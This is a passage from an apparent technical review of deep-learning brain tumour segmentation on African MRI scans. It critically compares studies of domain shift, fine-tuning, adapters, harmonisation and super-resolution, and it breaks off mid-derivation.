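Changing the disease lowers segmentation scores far more than moving to Nigerian hospitals does. Deng and colleagues' U-Net scored 0.392 on children's brain tumours, half its score on African scans. Zeineldin and colleagues' ensemble fell to 0.264 for the tumour core in children. These drops are not surprising, because children's tumours differ in location, appearance and labelling, but their size helps put phrases such as "severe domain shift" in perspective.

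*FSS-UBrain* (2026) describes a network that receives one outlined scan at test time, called the support, and outlines new scans by comparing them with it. Its weights come from BraTS 2020 and stay fixed. With African support cases it scored 0.780 on 85 African patients, and with BraTS 2023 support cases it scored 0.834 on 1,241 BraTS 2023 patients. This is not strictly an unadapted test, because the network receives an outlined African scan, but it is the largest comparison that tests both populations the same way. The gap of 0.054 may be slightly too big, because BraTS 2023 reuses many patients from earlier editions. Unless the team removed them, the network had trained on some of the BraTS 2023 test cases.

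Another version of the experiment used source examples instead of African ones. According to the paper, the origin of the example can change the outlines, but African examples are not always better.

| Study | Training data | African test cases | Dice on source-type cases | Dice on African cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeineldin and colleagues | 1,251 before surgery | not given | 0.896 | 0.945 |
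| Amod and colleagues (lesion-wise) | 1,251 before surgery | 15 | 0.801 | 0.800 |
| Deng and colleagues | 1,251 before surgery | 60 | not given | 0.784 |
| *FSS-UBrain* (one labelled example) | BraTS 2020 | 85 | 0.834 | 0.780 |
| *Addressing Domain Shift in Low-Resource Neuroimaging* | 1,251 before surgery | not given | 0.891 after fine-tuning | 0.681 |
| Yu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | about 1,350 after treatment | 60 | 0.705 | 0.595 |
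| Adhikari and colleagues | 1,251 before surgery | 35 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

None of these studies controls for scanner, tumour or labels. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) applies a model trained on BraTS 2020 to African scans and calls this "a strict cross-continental generalization test" because patients, protocols and sites all differ from those in the training data. With all three changing at once, the test cannot show which difference lowered the score.

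Most of the studies run one trained network on both populations, which holds the model and its training data constant. *Addressing Domain Shift in Low-Resource Neuroimaging* does not, because its source score comes from a fine-tuned network, and Deng and colleagues have no source score. No study varies model strength while keeping everything else fixed. Still, two of the three networks with a large drop were among those with the lowest source scores, and the strongest network had none. This pattern is only suggestive, because the test patients, metrics and training data changed along with the networks.

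### Claims without a usable measurement

The systematic review *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026) twice gives the loss in Dice on sub-Saharan scans as 3–5%. Neither passage names a model, a test set or the two scores behind the figure, or makes clear whether the loss is in percentage points or relative to the original score. The nearest result is the 5.4-point gap in *FSS-UBrain*, which appeared after the review. A loss of 3–5% may well be about right for a good network, but the review gives no measurement to support it.

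The claim that domain shift has no effect is equally weak. *Generative Style Transfer for MRI Image Segmentation* (Chepchirchir, Sunday and colleagues, 2025) examined domain shift by training on BraTS-GLI with and without the 60 African cases, and found "no significant effect". In cross-validation, a 3D nnU-Net scored 0.95 without the African cases and 0.93 with them, while a 2D one scored 0.91 without and 0.93 with.

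The African cases made up less than 5% of the combined data, so even if the network had scored 0.20 lower on each, the overall mean would have fallen by only 0.009. The statistical test compared a handful of training lengths, not patients. Neither network was an unadapted model tested on African scans alone.

Chepchirchir and colleagues used separate validation cases to test the 2D network trained on the combined data. It did worse on the African scans than on the BraTS-GLI ones. It did particularly badly on incomplete scans and outlined no tumour in one of them. Kaşkaya and Şen found that incomplete scans are not rare in this dataset, so a few empty outlines could account for much of a drop in the average score.

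Two results from stronger networks are also inconclusive. *Training Beyond Convergence* summarises a 2024 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who adapted the nnU-Net design that won BraTS 2021. According to the summary, only pre-training followed by fine-tuning generalised well, but it gives no score for the version trained on source data alone. Kirscher and colleagues measured the drop on a validation set that mixed African gliomas with other tumours.

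### Foundation models and a size-matched Dutch dataset

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images so that others can use it for many tasks. Mouheb and colleagues tested whether four such models work as well on African brain scans as on European ones. They used all 146 patients in BraTS-Africa and 150 chosen at random from the Erasmus Glioma Dataset, a Dutch collection. The Dutch labels mark only the whole tumour, so they merged the African labels into a single region to match.

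Two of the models, MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2, are built for segmentation and were not trained on either dataset. The user draws a box around the tumour on its middle slice, and the model outlines the tumour there and follows it through the other slices. The other two, 3DINO and BrainIAC, turn a scan into general-purpose features. Mouheb and colleagues froze both and trained a small decoder to convert the features into an outline, and they trained an ordinary U-Net from scratch as a baseline. For each dataset, they randomly split the patients in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, and repeated this five times.

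| Model | Local training cases | BraTS-Africa | Dutch, matched size | Dutch, 625 more training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM2 | none | 0.86 | 0.82 | – |
| Medical-SAM2 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 | – |
| 3DINO with decoder | about 75 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| BrainIAC with decoder | about 75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| U-Net from scratch | about 75 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The table gives results from combining all four sequences for the first two models and from FLAIR alone for the last three. With only FLAIR, MedSAM2 had the same scores, but Medical-SAM2 fell to 0.57 on the African scans and 0.70 on the Dutch ones.

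The differences between populations go in both directions. Mouheb and colleagues report differences of 0.05 or less for the three locally trained models, although the U-Net's is 0.07. With 625 more Dutch training cases, the U-Net improved by 0.20, BrainIAC by 0.18 and 3DINO by 0.04. Mouheb and colleagues conclude that performance differences "appear more related to dataset size than data origin".

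The two SAM-based models are the only ones in the study that had no African training data, and their results differ. MedSAM2 did slightly better on African scans and Medical-SAM2 clearly worse, especially on FLAIR, where the African tumours are fainter. Both models were given boxes taken from the reference outlines, which no hospital could provide. A box removes the risk of missing the tumour or marking the wrong place, which is how Kaşkaya and Şen's system lost most of its score. It also shows the tumour's size. If the tumour is an ellipse that touches all four sides of the box, filling the box gives a Dice of 0.88 on that slice without using the image. The task is harder on the other slices, but a score of 0.86 with such a box is not comparable with 0.80 from a network that has to find the tumour itself.

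The African set also includes 51 patients with tumours other than glioma, while the Dutch set contains only gliomas. These 51 could fully explain MedSAM2's higher score on the African set only if they averaged about 0.93, which would leave the African gliomas at the Dutch score of 0.82. That is possible but unlikely. The larger size of the African tumours could explain the higher score even if the model handles both sets of scans equally well.

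The study controls for the number of patients, the type of model and, in part, the labels, since all the outlines cover the whole tumour. It does not control for who drew the outlines, the scanners, or the kind and size of tumour. Because it uses only whole-tumour outlines, it also cannot detect a loss of accuracy in the enhancing rim, where thick slices should do the most harm.

The U-Net baseline is also weak. With four sequences as input, it scored 0.21 on the African scans and 0.34 on the Dutch ones, far worse than with FLAIR alone. The African scores had a standard deviation of 0.31 across the five splits. Extra sequences should not make a well-trained network worse, so training probably failed in some splits. *Training Beyond Convergence* reports a whole-tumour Dice of 0.923 for an nnU-Net trained on only 55 African cases. Its test patients were different and all had gliomas, but the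 gap between 0.55 and 0.92 is too large for that to be the main reason.

### A sharp drop or too little data

The two readings of the evidence partly concern different questions. One is about transfer, meaning how much worse a model performs when it moves from source hospitals to African ones, and the other is about scarcity, meaning how much worse African models are because they have fewer cases to learn from. Mouheb and colleagues studied scarcity. They trained and tested some models on African scans and others on Dutch scans, and the two groups did about equally well with equal numbers of cases. This means models can learn to segment the whole tumour about as well from African scans as from Dutch ones. But they didn't run any of the networks trained on Dutch scans on African patients, so the experiment cannot rule out a sharp drop on transfer.

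The 625 extra cases have the same limitation, because they came from the same Dutch dataset as the test patients. They show that more local data helps a Dutch model. It is reasonable to guess that 625 more African cases would help an African model as much, but the result doesn't show whether 625 Dutch cases would help on African scans.

The origin of the training data probably matters for segmenting the whole tumour on African scans, through the images, the outlining or both. In Amod and colleagues' results, adding 60 African cases to 1,251 source cases improved whole-tumour segmentation far more than such a small increase should if all cases were interchangeable. Their results for the tumour core and enhancing tumour are consistent with only the number of cases mattering. If that were so, a network trained on source cases should do as well on African scans as on source scans, apart from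 differences in how hard the tumours are.

Whether about 60 African cases train a better model than 1,251 cases from elsewhere depends heavily on the network and its training, so neither origin nor quantity matters more as a general rule. Three teams trained the same network both ways. Amod and colleagues scored 0.59 with African data alone and 0.80 with data from elsewhere alone, and *Addressing Domain Shift in Low-Resource Neuroimaging* reported 0.589 and 0.681. Adhikari and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.72 for African data and 0.50 for data from elsewhere. The nnU-Net in *Training Beyond Convergence*, trained on 55 African cases, reached a lesion-wise mean of 0.84 on 35 patients, slightly above the 0.80 that Amod and colleagues reached on 15 patients with 1,251 cases from elsewhere.

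A drop of 0.1 to 0.2 in Dice on African scans is well documented for weak networks. Strong networks could easily lose around 0.05 without anyone having detected it, because the best evidence is one comparison on 15 patients and another whose reference outlines may favour the model. The scarcity of African data limits the field, most clearly in testing. A well-configured network can learn a good deal from 55 cases, but 15 or 35 test cases are too few to show whether a model trained elsewhere has lost 0.05 in Dice.

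## Pre-training on large datasets and fine-tuning on African scans

Most teams that build a model for BraTS-Africa pre-train a network on the BraTS-GLI cases, then fine-tune it on the 60 African cases. The leading entry in the 2024 African challenge did this, according to *Improving Pre-trained Adult Glioma Segmentation Models Using only Post-processing Techniques* (2025). Where teams have compared this approach with training on African cases alone, pre-training has improved the mean Dice by 0.05 to 0.25. The gain varies mostly because the African-only networks differ widely in quality.

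### Why pre-training should help

A segmentation network has millions of weights. Many settings of those weights fit 60 cases well, but most of them would do badly on a new patient. Pre-training on 1,251 patients narrows the choice, because the network can learn what normal brain looks like, that an enhancing rim usually surrounds a necrotic centre, and that oedema lies outside the core. All of this holds in Nigeria too, so fine-tuning only has to adjust for what differs, such as thicker slices, fainter tumours on FLAIR and the annotators' way of outlining oedema.

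Let L_i(θ) be the loss on case i, a measure of how badly a network with weights θ matches the reference outline. Fine-tuning starts from the source weights θ_S and lowers the average loss over n African cases in small steps. A short run stays close to its starting point, much as if the training minimised

(1/n) × Σ L_i(θ) + λ × ‖θ − θ_S‖²

where λ is the strength of the pull back towards θ_S. A very large λ leaves the unadapted model unchanged. With λ near zero, the 60 cases decide almost everything.

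Training on the merged datasets instead minimises the average loss over 1,311 cases, of which 4.6% are African. Where the two populations call for different outlines, the source cases therefore have more influence on what the network learns. Fine-tuning ends with a stage in which only the African cases contribute to the loss.

Fine-tuning can make the network overfit, which means that it memorises details of the 60 patients that do not recur in others. It can also make the network forget abilities from pre-training that the African cases did not require. Forgetting matters if one model must work for both populations, and also if the lost ability would have helped with an unusual African patient.

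### The regimes compared

The table gives the mean Dice over the three tumour regions. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because test patients and scoring differ between rows.

| Study and network | African test cases | African only | Source only | Merged | Pre-trained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amod and colleagues, U-Net (lesion-wise) | 15 | 0.591 | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.822 |
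| *Addressing Domain Shift in Low-Resource Neuroimaging*, transformer | not given | 0.589 | 0.681 | – | 0.842 |
| Adhikari and colleagues, MedNeXt-S | 35 | 0.72 | 0.50 | – | 0.77 |
| Musah and colleagues, nnU-Net (lesion-wise) | 35 | 0.810 | – | 0.799 | – |
| Musah and colleagues, SwinUNETR-v2 | 12 | 0.69 | – | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Amod and colleagues ran all four regimes and scored each on the same 15 African patients. Their merged and fine-tuned networks had the same 1,311 cases available, but the whole-tumour Dice was 0.774 after merging and 0.908 after fine-tuning, so the order and weighting of the cases seem to matter a lot. Part of the difference may come from the number of networks, however. They trained five networks on different splits for the fine-tuned version and only one for the merged version, and several networks together usually perform better than one.

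The fine-tuned network's whole-tumour score was 0.16 higher than the source-only network's. With 15 patients, the 95% interval for this gain is about ±0.15 if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. Pairing the scores by patient would probably narrow it. This gain is the study's strongest evidence that fine-tuning helped.

Fine-tuning lowered the scores for the other two regions, from 0.822 to 0.796 for tumour core and from 0.833 to 0.762 for enhancing tumour. Four of the 15 patients scored below 0.5 on enhancing tumour. Much of the decline comes from one patient, whose oedema was in parts as bright as tumour core or enhancing tumour. This caused errors in every version of the network, but most in the fine-tuned one. Without this patient, the drop shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03 for enhancing tumour and from 0.03 to below 0.02 for tumour core. The fine-tuned network may have forgotten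 something useful about enhancement, but 14 patients are too few to confirm a drop of 0.03.

Musah and colleagues, in *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods*, used a more balanced mix, adding 200 randomly chosen BraTS 2021 cases to the 60 African ones. nnU-Net's score rose from 0.846 to 0.872 for whole tumour but fell by 0.02 for tumour core and 0.04 for enhancing tumour. The team attributed the losses to differences in image quality and annotation between the datasets. With 35 patients, chance explains changes of this size equally well.

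Musah and colleagues' SwinUNETR-v2, which combines a transformer with convolutions, gained far more from source data. It scored 0.69 when trained on African cases alone and 0.87 after pre-training. (The paper gives an average of 0.72 for African cases alone, but its three regional scores average 0.685.) Transformers usually need more examples than convolutional networks because they start with fewer built-in assumptions about images. The transformer in *Addressing Domain Shift in Low-Resource Neuroimaging* also improved, by about 0.25. Musah and colleagues scored SwinUNETR-v2 on just 12 cases held out from training. They also list 0.88 for a version trained only on BraTS 2021, but it is unclear whether they scored that version on African patients.

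### African-only training as a baseline

The low African-only scores of 0.59 to 0.72 are due as much to the networks as to the data. In *Training Beyond Convergence*, an nnU-Net trained on 55 African cases for 200 epochs (each a fixed number of training steps) scored 0.866 for enhancing tumour, 0.863 for the core and 0.923 for the whole tumour. This took about six hours on one graphics card. Training for 3,500 epochs took roughly five days and raised the enhancing tumour score to 0.902 and the core score to 0.901, while the whole tumour score stayed the same.

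The team describes this late gain as "grokking", a sudden improvement long after a network seems to have memorised its training data. Whatever the cause, the extra epochs did not lower the average scores, so overfitting on about 55 cases is not inevitable. But nnU-Net does not always produce good results. Kalu and Emegoakor (2025), in *Optimizing the nnU-Net model for brain tumor (Glioma) segmentation*, used it on the 60-case dataset and reported only 0.84 for the whole tumour and 0.82 for the core.

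Musah and colleagues' best model, a "finetuned MedNeXt", started from weights trained on the same African cases and never trained on BraTS-GLI. The second round of African training raised MedNeXt's lesion-wise mean from 0.824 to 0.841 and nnU-Net's from 0.810 to 0.817. But MedNeXt's whole-scan Dice fell from 0.893 to 0.887, and its whole-scan HD95 worsened from 11.6 to 21.5 mm. The conclusion that fine-tuning "consistently improved performance" is therefore too strong even for further training on the same cases, and the results for these two models are not evidence that pre-training on other datasets helps.

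They do expose a problem with the other comparisons, in which the pre-trained network has had many more training steps than the one that starts from scratch on 60 cases. If more steps on the same African cases also help, then some of the improvement attributed to the source data comes from longer training. A fair test would give both networks the same total training time.

The 2024 experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to testing pre-training with a strong network. They took the nnU-Net design that won BraTS 2021, pre-trained it on BraTS-GLI and fine-tuned it on the African cases. On the 35 validation cases, it scored 0.882 for enhancing tumour, 0.840 for the core and 0.926 for the whole tumour. The mean HD95 was 22.3 mm, compared with 30.4 mm for the same design trained on African cases alone. They also called the African-only results good, but submitted the fine-tuned version,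 which came second in the challenge.

An 8 mm improvement could come from two or three bad outlines. If a model misses one region completely in one of 35 patients, the BraTS penalty adds 3.6 mm to the average over the three regions. Two extra failures on the core would also account for the gap between the fine-tuned model's HD95 of 37.5 mm for the core and 15.3 mm for enhancing tumour.

*Training Beyond Convergence* reports that Zhao and colleagues tested a third regime, training only on the BraTS-GLI cases, and implies that it generalised poorly. Their own paper lists no such test, and its third arm trained on African scans enlarged by super-resolution. The experiment therefore supports fine-tuning over African-only training, but it does not show how much worse an unadapted nnU-Net performs.

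Zhao and colleagues' Dice scores, which average 0.883, also may or may not be lesion-wise. The 3,500-epoch network trained only on African cases averaged 0.908 by whole-scan Dice and 0.860 by lesion-wise Dice. Pre-training therefore added about 0.02 if Zhao and colleagues' scores are lesion-wise, but did not beat long local training if they are whole-scan. Source data probably improves the Dice score of a strong convolutional network by a few hundredths at most.

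### What overfitting looks like

Amod and colleagues conclude that training on 60 African cases alone leads to overfitting. Their African-only networks scored 0.887 in cross-validation, where each network segments the African training cases it did not train on, but 0.591 on the 15 validation patients. The fine-tuned networks' scores fell much less, from 0.917 to 0.822. The cross-validation scores are somewhat optimistic because Amod and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on those same held-out cases.

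The drop may also come partly from a change of measure, because the challenge server scored each lesion separately, while the cross-validation probably used whole-scan Dice. *Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning for improved Convolutional Baseline for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, by Adhikari and colleagues, reports both measures for the same outlines, and the African-only network scored 0.72 on one and 0.35 on the other. Changing the measure can therefore produce a gap as large as the one Amod and colleagues saw, even when the patients are the same.

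Adhikari and colleagues' figures also hint at the kind of error involved. For the whole tumour, the African-only network had a whole-scan Dice of 0.77 and a lesion-wise Dice of 0.26. If each patient has one tumour, which the network outlines at 0.77, and the network also marks k false lesions, then

0.77 / (1 + k) = 0.26

and k is about 2. Two false lesions per patient would put the lesion-wise HD95 at about 260 mm, and the reported figure is 255 mm. After pre-training and adaptation, the whole-scan Dice was 0.88 and the lesion-wise Dice 0.81, which corresponds to about one false lesion in every 12 patients. Pre-training seems to have taught the network mainly to leave healthy brain alone. That is plausible, since 1,251 patients contain far more examples of harmless bright spots than 60 do.

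### Forgetting

There is little evidence on whether fine-tuning makes models worse on their source data. The transformer in *Addressing Domain Shift in Low-Resource Neuroimaging* reportedly kept its source performance after fine-tuning. Amod and colleagues tested their source-only network on 219 BraTS-GLI patients but did not test the fine-tuned network on them, so any loss is unknown.

A hospital in Lagos that treats only local patients may not care if fine-tuning lowers a model's scores on American scans, and it can keep a copy of the original weights. The more serious worry is that the fine-tuned model may do worse on a rare patient whose tumour resembles some of the 1,251 source cases but none of the 60 African ones. An average over 15 or 35 patients is unlikely to reveal that kind of loss.

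### Adapters

Adhikari and colleagues tried to limit overfitting by keeping the pre-trained weights fixed and training only small added modules, called adapters. If f is the output of a block in the pre-trained network, the adapter changes it to

f′ = f + Adapter(f)

The next block receives f′ instead of f. If the adapter outputs zero, the network behaves exactly as before, so the adapter only has to learn a correction. Removing the adapters restores the source model, so nothing it learned is permanently lost.

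Their adapter first filters each channel of f separately (a depthwise convolution), then normalises the result, expands it to more channels, applies a nonlinear function and projects it back to the original number of channels. Written from the inside out, with DC for the depthwise convolution, LN for normalisation, EL for the expansion, GELU for the nonlinear function and PL for the projection,

Adapter(f) = PL(GELU(EL(LN(DC(f)))))

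Placing the adapters in sequence with the network's own layers gave a mean Dice of 0.80, and placing them in parallel gave 0.78.

The adapters add about 3.5 million parameters (11.2%), bringing the total to 35 million. Only the adapter weights are trained, compared with 31.5 million weights in full fine-tuning. Training took about 4 hours, compared with 10 for full fine-tuning. Training time fell less than the number of trainable weights because each step still runs the scan through the whole network and passes the errors back through the fixed layers.

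| Measure on 35 African cases | African only | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Whole tumour Dice | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Tumour core Dice | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Enhancing tumour Dice | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Mean lesion-wise Dice | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Mean lesion-wise HD95 | 208 mm | 62 mm | 63 mm |

Their own tables label the African-only network "without fine-tuning". It is easy to mistake for the unadapted model, which scored 0.50.

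The difference between African-only training and adapters is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), but the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning could easily be (p = 0.63). If the second p-value came from a t-test on the Dice difference of 0.03, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.10 to +0.16, so either method could be considerably better. Adhikari and colleagues also conclude from their box plots that full fine-tuning gave much less variable results, but the standard deviations they report, 0.21 for full fine-tuning and 0.19 for adapters, do not show that.

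Whole-scan Dice for enhancing tumour hardly improved under either method. Downsampling the scans had already blurred any thin rim, and neither pre-training nor adapters can restore that detail.

Kaşkaya and Şen used a low-rank adapter to turn a general medical model into a glioma model. The adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, W′ = W + B × A. They trained it on BraTS 2020 and tested the model on the 95 African patients without training on any African scans, so this section treats the model as unadapted.

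### Does low sensitivity mean over-segmentation?

The abstract by Adhikari and colleagues says that the adapter model tends to over-segment, and gives as evidence a specificity of 0.99 alongside a sensitivity of only 0.75. The definitions point the other way. With TP for tumour voxels that the model marked, FN for those it missed, FP for healthy voxels that it marked and TN for healthy voxels that it left alone,

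sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

A sensitivity of 0.75 means the model missed a quarter of the tumour on average, which is under-segmentation. Over-segmentation lowers specificity only slightly, because nearly all of the image is healthy tissue or empty background. In a volume of 8.9 million voxels with a tumour of 163 mL, a model could wrongly mark 88 mL of healthy tissue, more than half the tumour's volume, and still have a specificity of 0.99.

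The reported sensitivities are also inconsistent with the Dice scores. Dice cannot exceed 2S / (1 + S), where S is the sensitivity, because that is the score when a model marks no healthy tissue as tumour. This limit is a concave function of S, so it also holds for averages over patients. A sensitivity of 0.75 limits Dice to 0.86, but the reported whole-tumour Dice is 0.88. For the network trained only on African scans, a sensitivity of 0.36 limits Dice to 0.53, but the reported value is 0.77.

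The two measures must therefore come from different calculations. The sensitivity may be an average over lesions that counts every false lesion as zero, as lesion-wise Dice does. A low value could then reflect either missed tumour or false lesions. Under the plain definition of sensitivity, the result points to missed tumour. The two numbers do not demonstrate over-segmentation under any definition.

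### How much target data is enough

In *Transfer Learning for Domain Adaptation in MRI*, Ghafoorian, Mehrtash and colleagues (2017) trained a network to segment white matter hyperintensities, small bright areas that are common in patients with disease of the brain's small vessels. The training data were FLAIR scans from 2006 with 5 mm slices. When the network was tested on scans of some of the same patients from 2011, with 3 mm slices, Dice fell from 0.76 to 0.005. The newer scans had better contrast, so a change of protocol can break a network even when it improves the images.

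Fine-tuning on two of the new scans raised Dice to 0.63, while a network trained from scratch on the same two reached 0.15. With so few cases, retraining only the last layers worked best, because retraining more of the network caused overfitting. With more cases, retraining some of the deeper convolutional layers also helped. Retraining the first layers, which detect edges and simple shapes, rarely helped.

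The collapse to 0.005 should not be taken as typical. The network took patches of 32 × 32 pixels as input, and the only data augmentation was flipping them. Even the weakest unadapted network on BraTS-Africa still had a Dice of 0.50. A glioma is also much larger and easier to find than a small white matter lesion.

In August 2026, Grande and colleagues measured how brain tumour segmentation improves with more fine-tuning data. They pre-trained a network on either BraTS 2020 or BraTS 2024 and fine-tuned it on growing shares of the other dataset, in steps of 10%. Performance levelled off near its ceiling at 10% to 20% of the target cases.

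Ten per cent of BraTS-Africa's training set would be six patients, but the percentages do not carry over, since what a network learns from is patients and not shares of a dataset. If the shares refer to the 70% of patients that Grande and colleagues set aside for training, they correspond to these numbers:

| Direction | Training patients in the target dataset | 10–20% of them |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS 2020 to BraTS 2024 | about 945 | 95 to 189 |
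| BraTS 2024 to BraTS 2020 | about 258 | 26 to 52 |

In the first direction, the gap was about 20 Dice points, and closing it required at least as many patients as there are released African gliomas. In the second, fine-tuning required fewer patients than BraTS-Africa provides, but the network started only one point behind the supposed upper limit, a network trained on BraTS 2020 itself. Fine-tuning added about five points, so the network must have passed that limit, perhaps because it had learned from both datasets.

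The task was also easier than the one in BraTS-Africa. Grande and colleagues used FLAIR alone, outlined the tumour as a single region and included only slices that contain tumour. Their test therefore could not detect false lesions in tumour-free slices, the kind of error that seems to have hurt Adhikari and colleagues' African-only network most. Neither of Grande and colleagues' datasets has African scans, and the shift between them is largely from untreated to treated tumours.

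For African scans, there is no curve showing how the segmentation score changes with the number of fine-tuning cases. The African experiments above used all 60 cases or nearly all of them, so each gives only one point on that curve, at about 50 to 60 patients. Their results suggest that 60 cases are enough to recover much of the whole-tumour score, but they cannot show whether 20 would have done as well or 200 would do better. No African dataset is large enough to show where the score stops improving. The closest indication comes from Mouheb and colleagues' Dutch results, where extra local cases helped one pre-trained model (BrainIAC) almost as much as they helped a U-Net trained from scratch, but helped another (3DINO) very little.

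*Domain-Adaptive Transformer for Data-Efficient Glioma Segmentation in Sub-Saharan MRI* (2025) describes a network that was also pre-trained on BraTS 2023 and fine-tuned on 60 African cases. It identifies the small labelled set as the main limit on how well the network generalises. It proposes larger African datasets and self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from scans without tumour outlines, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Unlabelled African scans should be easier to gather than labelled ones because radiologists' time is scarce.

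Repeating fine-tuning with 10, 20 and 40 of the 60 cases, using several random selections at each size, would need only one graphics card for a few weeks at four to ten hours a run. The 35 validation patients would be enough to detect a steep improvement as cases are added, but probably not a difference of 0.02 between 40 and 60 cases.

### Training without moving the scans

Amod and colleagues suggest federated training as a way for hospitals to contribute without sending their scans elsewhere. Each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own patients and sends back only the weights. A central server then combines them, usually as

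θ = Σ_k (n_k / N) × θ_k

where θ_k are the weights from hospital k, n_k is its number of cases and N is the total. The server returns the average to the hospitals and the cycle repeats.

Amod and colleagues pooled all the scans in one place and did not test federated training. With the usual weighting by number of cases, African hospitals holding 60 of 1,311 cases would get 4.6% of the weight. African cases were diluted to the same degree in merged training, which did no better than training on source data alone. Federated training with source hospitals would probably still need a final round of fine-tuning on African cases.

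Another, simpler way to keep the scans where they are is for one institution to pre-train the network on public data and send the weights to an African hospital, which fine-tunes them on its own patients' scans. Amod and colleagues included their fine-tuned model partly to see whether this was feasible, and each training run needed one graphics card with 16 or 32 GB of memory. Patient numbers are a harder constraint. Sixty training cases from six or seven centres average only nine or ten per centre, so a single hospital would have much less data than any of the African experiments used.

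## Harmonisation, super-resolution, augmentation and style transfer

Besides fine-tuning the network, teams working on BraTS-Africa have tried changing the images, either to make African scans look more like source scans or to provide more varied training data.

| Method | Input | What it computes | Output | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation | A scan and a reference | A new brightness for each voxel | The same scan with the reference's range of brightness | Training, and every new patient |
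| Super-resolution | A coarse scan | Fine detail, predicted from other scans | The same scan on a finer grid | Training, and every new patient |
| Augmentation | A scan and its outline | Random changes to shape, noise or contrast | Extra training cases | Training only |
| Style transfer | An African scan and a source scan | An image with the anatomy of the African scan and the texture of the source scan | Extra training cases | Training only |

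### Harmonisation

MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so the same tissue can have a value of 300 on one scanner and 900 on another. The simplest remedy is per-scan normalisation, which nnU-Net applies to each sequence by default:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness inside the brain. This normalisation removes differences in scale and offset, but it cannot make a faint tumour stand out. Kaşkaya and Şen's FLAIR contrast index, which was lower for the African tumours, does not change, because the normalisation scales the difference between tumour and brain by the same factor as the spread of brain brightness.

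Histogram matching goes further and also changes the shape of the brightness distribution. Let F_s(x) be the share of voxels in the scan with a brightness of at most x, and F_r the same for a reference scan. Then

M(x) = F_r⁻¹(F_s(x))

Histogram matching gives a voxel brighter than 80% of its own scan the value that is brighter than 80% of the reference. This can stretch or compress contrast, but it never reverses which of two voxels is brighter. Oedema that is as dark as normal brain before matching is still as dark afterwards.

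Matching also assumes that both scans contain the same mix of tissues, a poor assumption when patients present late. Suppose both brains measure 1,300 mL and the abnormal tissue is the brightest part of each FLAIR image. A tumour of 163 mL, the median whole-tumour volume for the African patients, fills 12.5% of the brain, while a 100 mL tumour in a reference patient fills 7.7%. Matching gives the reference's tumour brightness to the brightest 7.7% of the African scan and the brightness of normal brain to everything else, including 63 mL of tumour. Per-scan normalisation has the same problem to a much smaller degree. If the tumour is two standard deviations brighter than normal brain, the larger tumour loses only about 5% of its contrast relative to the smaller one.

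*Domain-Adaptive Transformer for Data-Efficient Glioma Segmentation in Sub-Saharan MRI* is the main test of harmonisation on African gliomas. Its network, SegFormer3D+, uses histogram matching, first layers that split the image into smooth and sharp components, and attention modules that give more weight to the most useful locations and channels. To balance the cross-validation folds, the team grouped the patients into three clusters using 18 brightness statistics from each harmonised FLAIR scan. They tested the fine-tuned network on the 35 validation cases, then removed one component at a time.

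| Version | Mean Dice | p-value against the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full SegFormer3D+ | 0.81 | – |
| Without histogram matching | 0.79 | 0.031 |
| Without the smooth and sharp split | 0.80 | 0.089 |
| Without the attention modules | 0.79 | 0.019 |
| Without the sorting step | 0.80 | 0.067 |
| Without all four | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

Removing only histogram matching is the right way to isolate its effect, and the score fell by 0.02 in each of the three tumour regions. But the sorting step used the harmonised scans, so removing the matching may also have changed the folds. A difference of 0.02 is also about the smallest that a test on 35 patients can detect, and the p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after correction for five comparisons. The only reference scan named in the paper is a contrast-enhanced T1 scan. If the team also matched the FLAIR and T2 scans to it, those scans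 were given the brightness distribution of a different kind of image.

The comparisons with other networks do not isolate the effect of harmonisation. SegFormer3D+ scored 0.02 higher than nnU-Net's 0.79, but the two have different architectures, and it is unclear whether nnU-Net received harmonised scans. Every network was also trained with the same settings, including 25 epochs of fine-tuning on blocks of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, instead of nnU-Net using its own. The nnU-Net in *Training Beyond Convergence*, which was trained on 55 African cases with its own settings and no histogram matching, averaged 0.88 after 200 epochs. Its lesion-wise average of 0.84 is also above SegFormer3D+'s 0.81. Even if histogram matching helped a weak training setup, it may not help a stronger one.

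### Super-resolution

A super-resolution network learns from pairs of coarse and fine images. It first interpolates the coarse image onto the fine grid, giving u, and then predicts a correction R:

x̂ = u + R(u)

In *Transferring Knowledge from High-Quality to Low-Quality MRI for Adult Glioma Diagnosis*, Zhao, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a 20-layer network of this kind to double the resolution of the African scans, then trained their segmentation model on the enlarged scans alone, without pre-training. Their example image looks smoother afterwards, with more contrast between brain structures.

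Super-resolution did not improve the segmentation. Dice was 0.822 for enhancing tumour, 0.831 for the core and 0.886 for the whole tumour, an average of 0.846. The mean HD95 was 30.2 mm, against 30.4 mm for the same model trained on the original African scans. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the scanners had lost information at acquisition and that super-resolution could not recover it.

Information theory supports them. Let T be the patient's true tumour, Y the scan and g any processing step applied to it. The mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, obeys

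I(T; g(Y)) ≤ I(T; Y)

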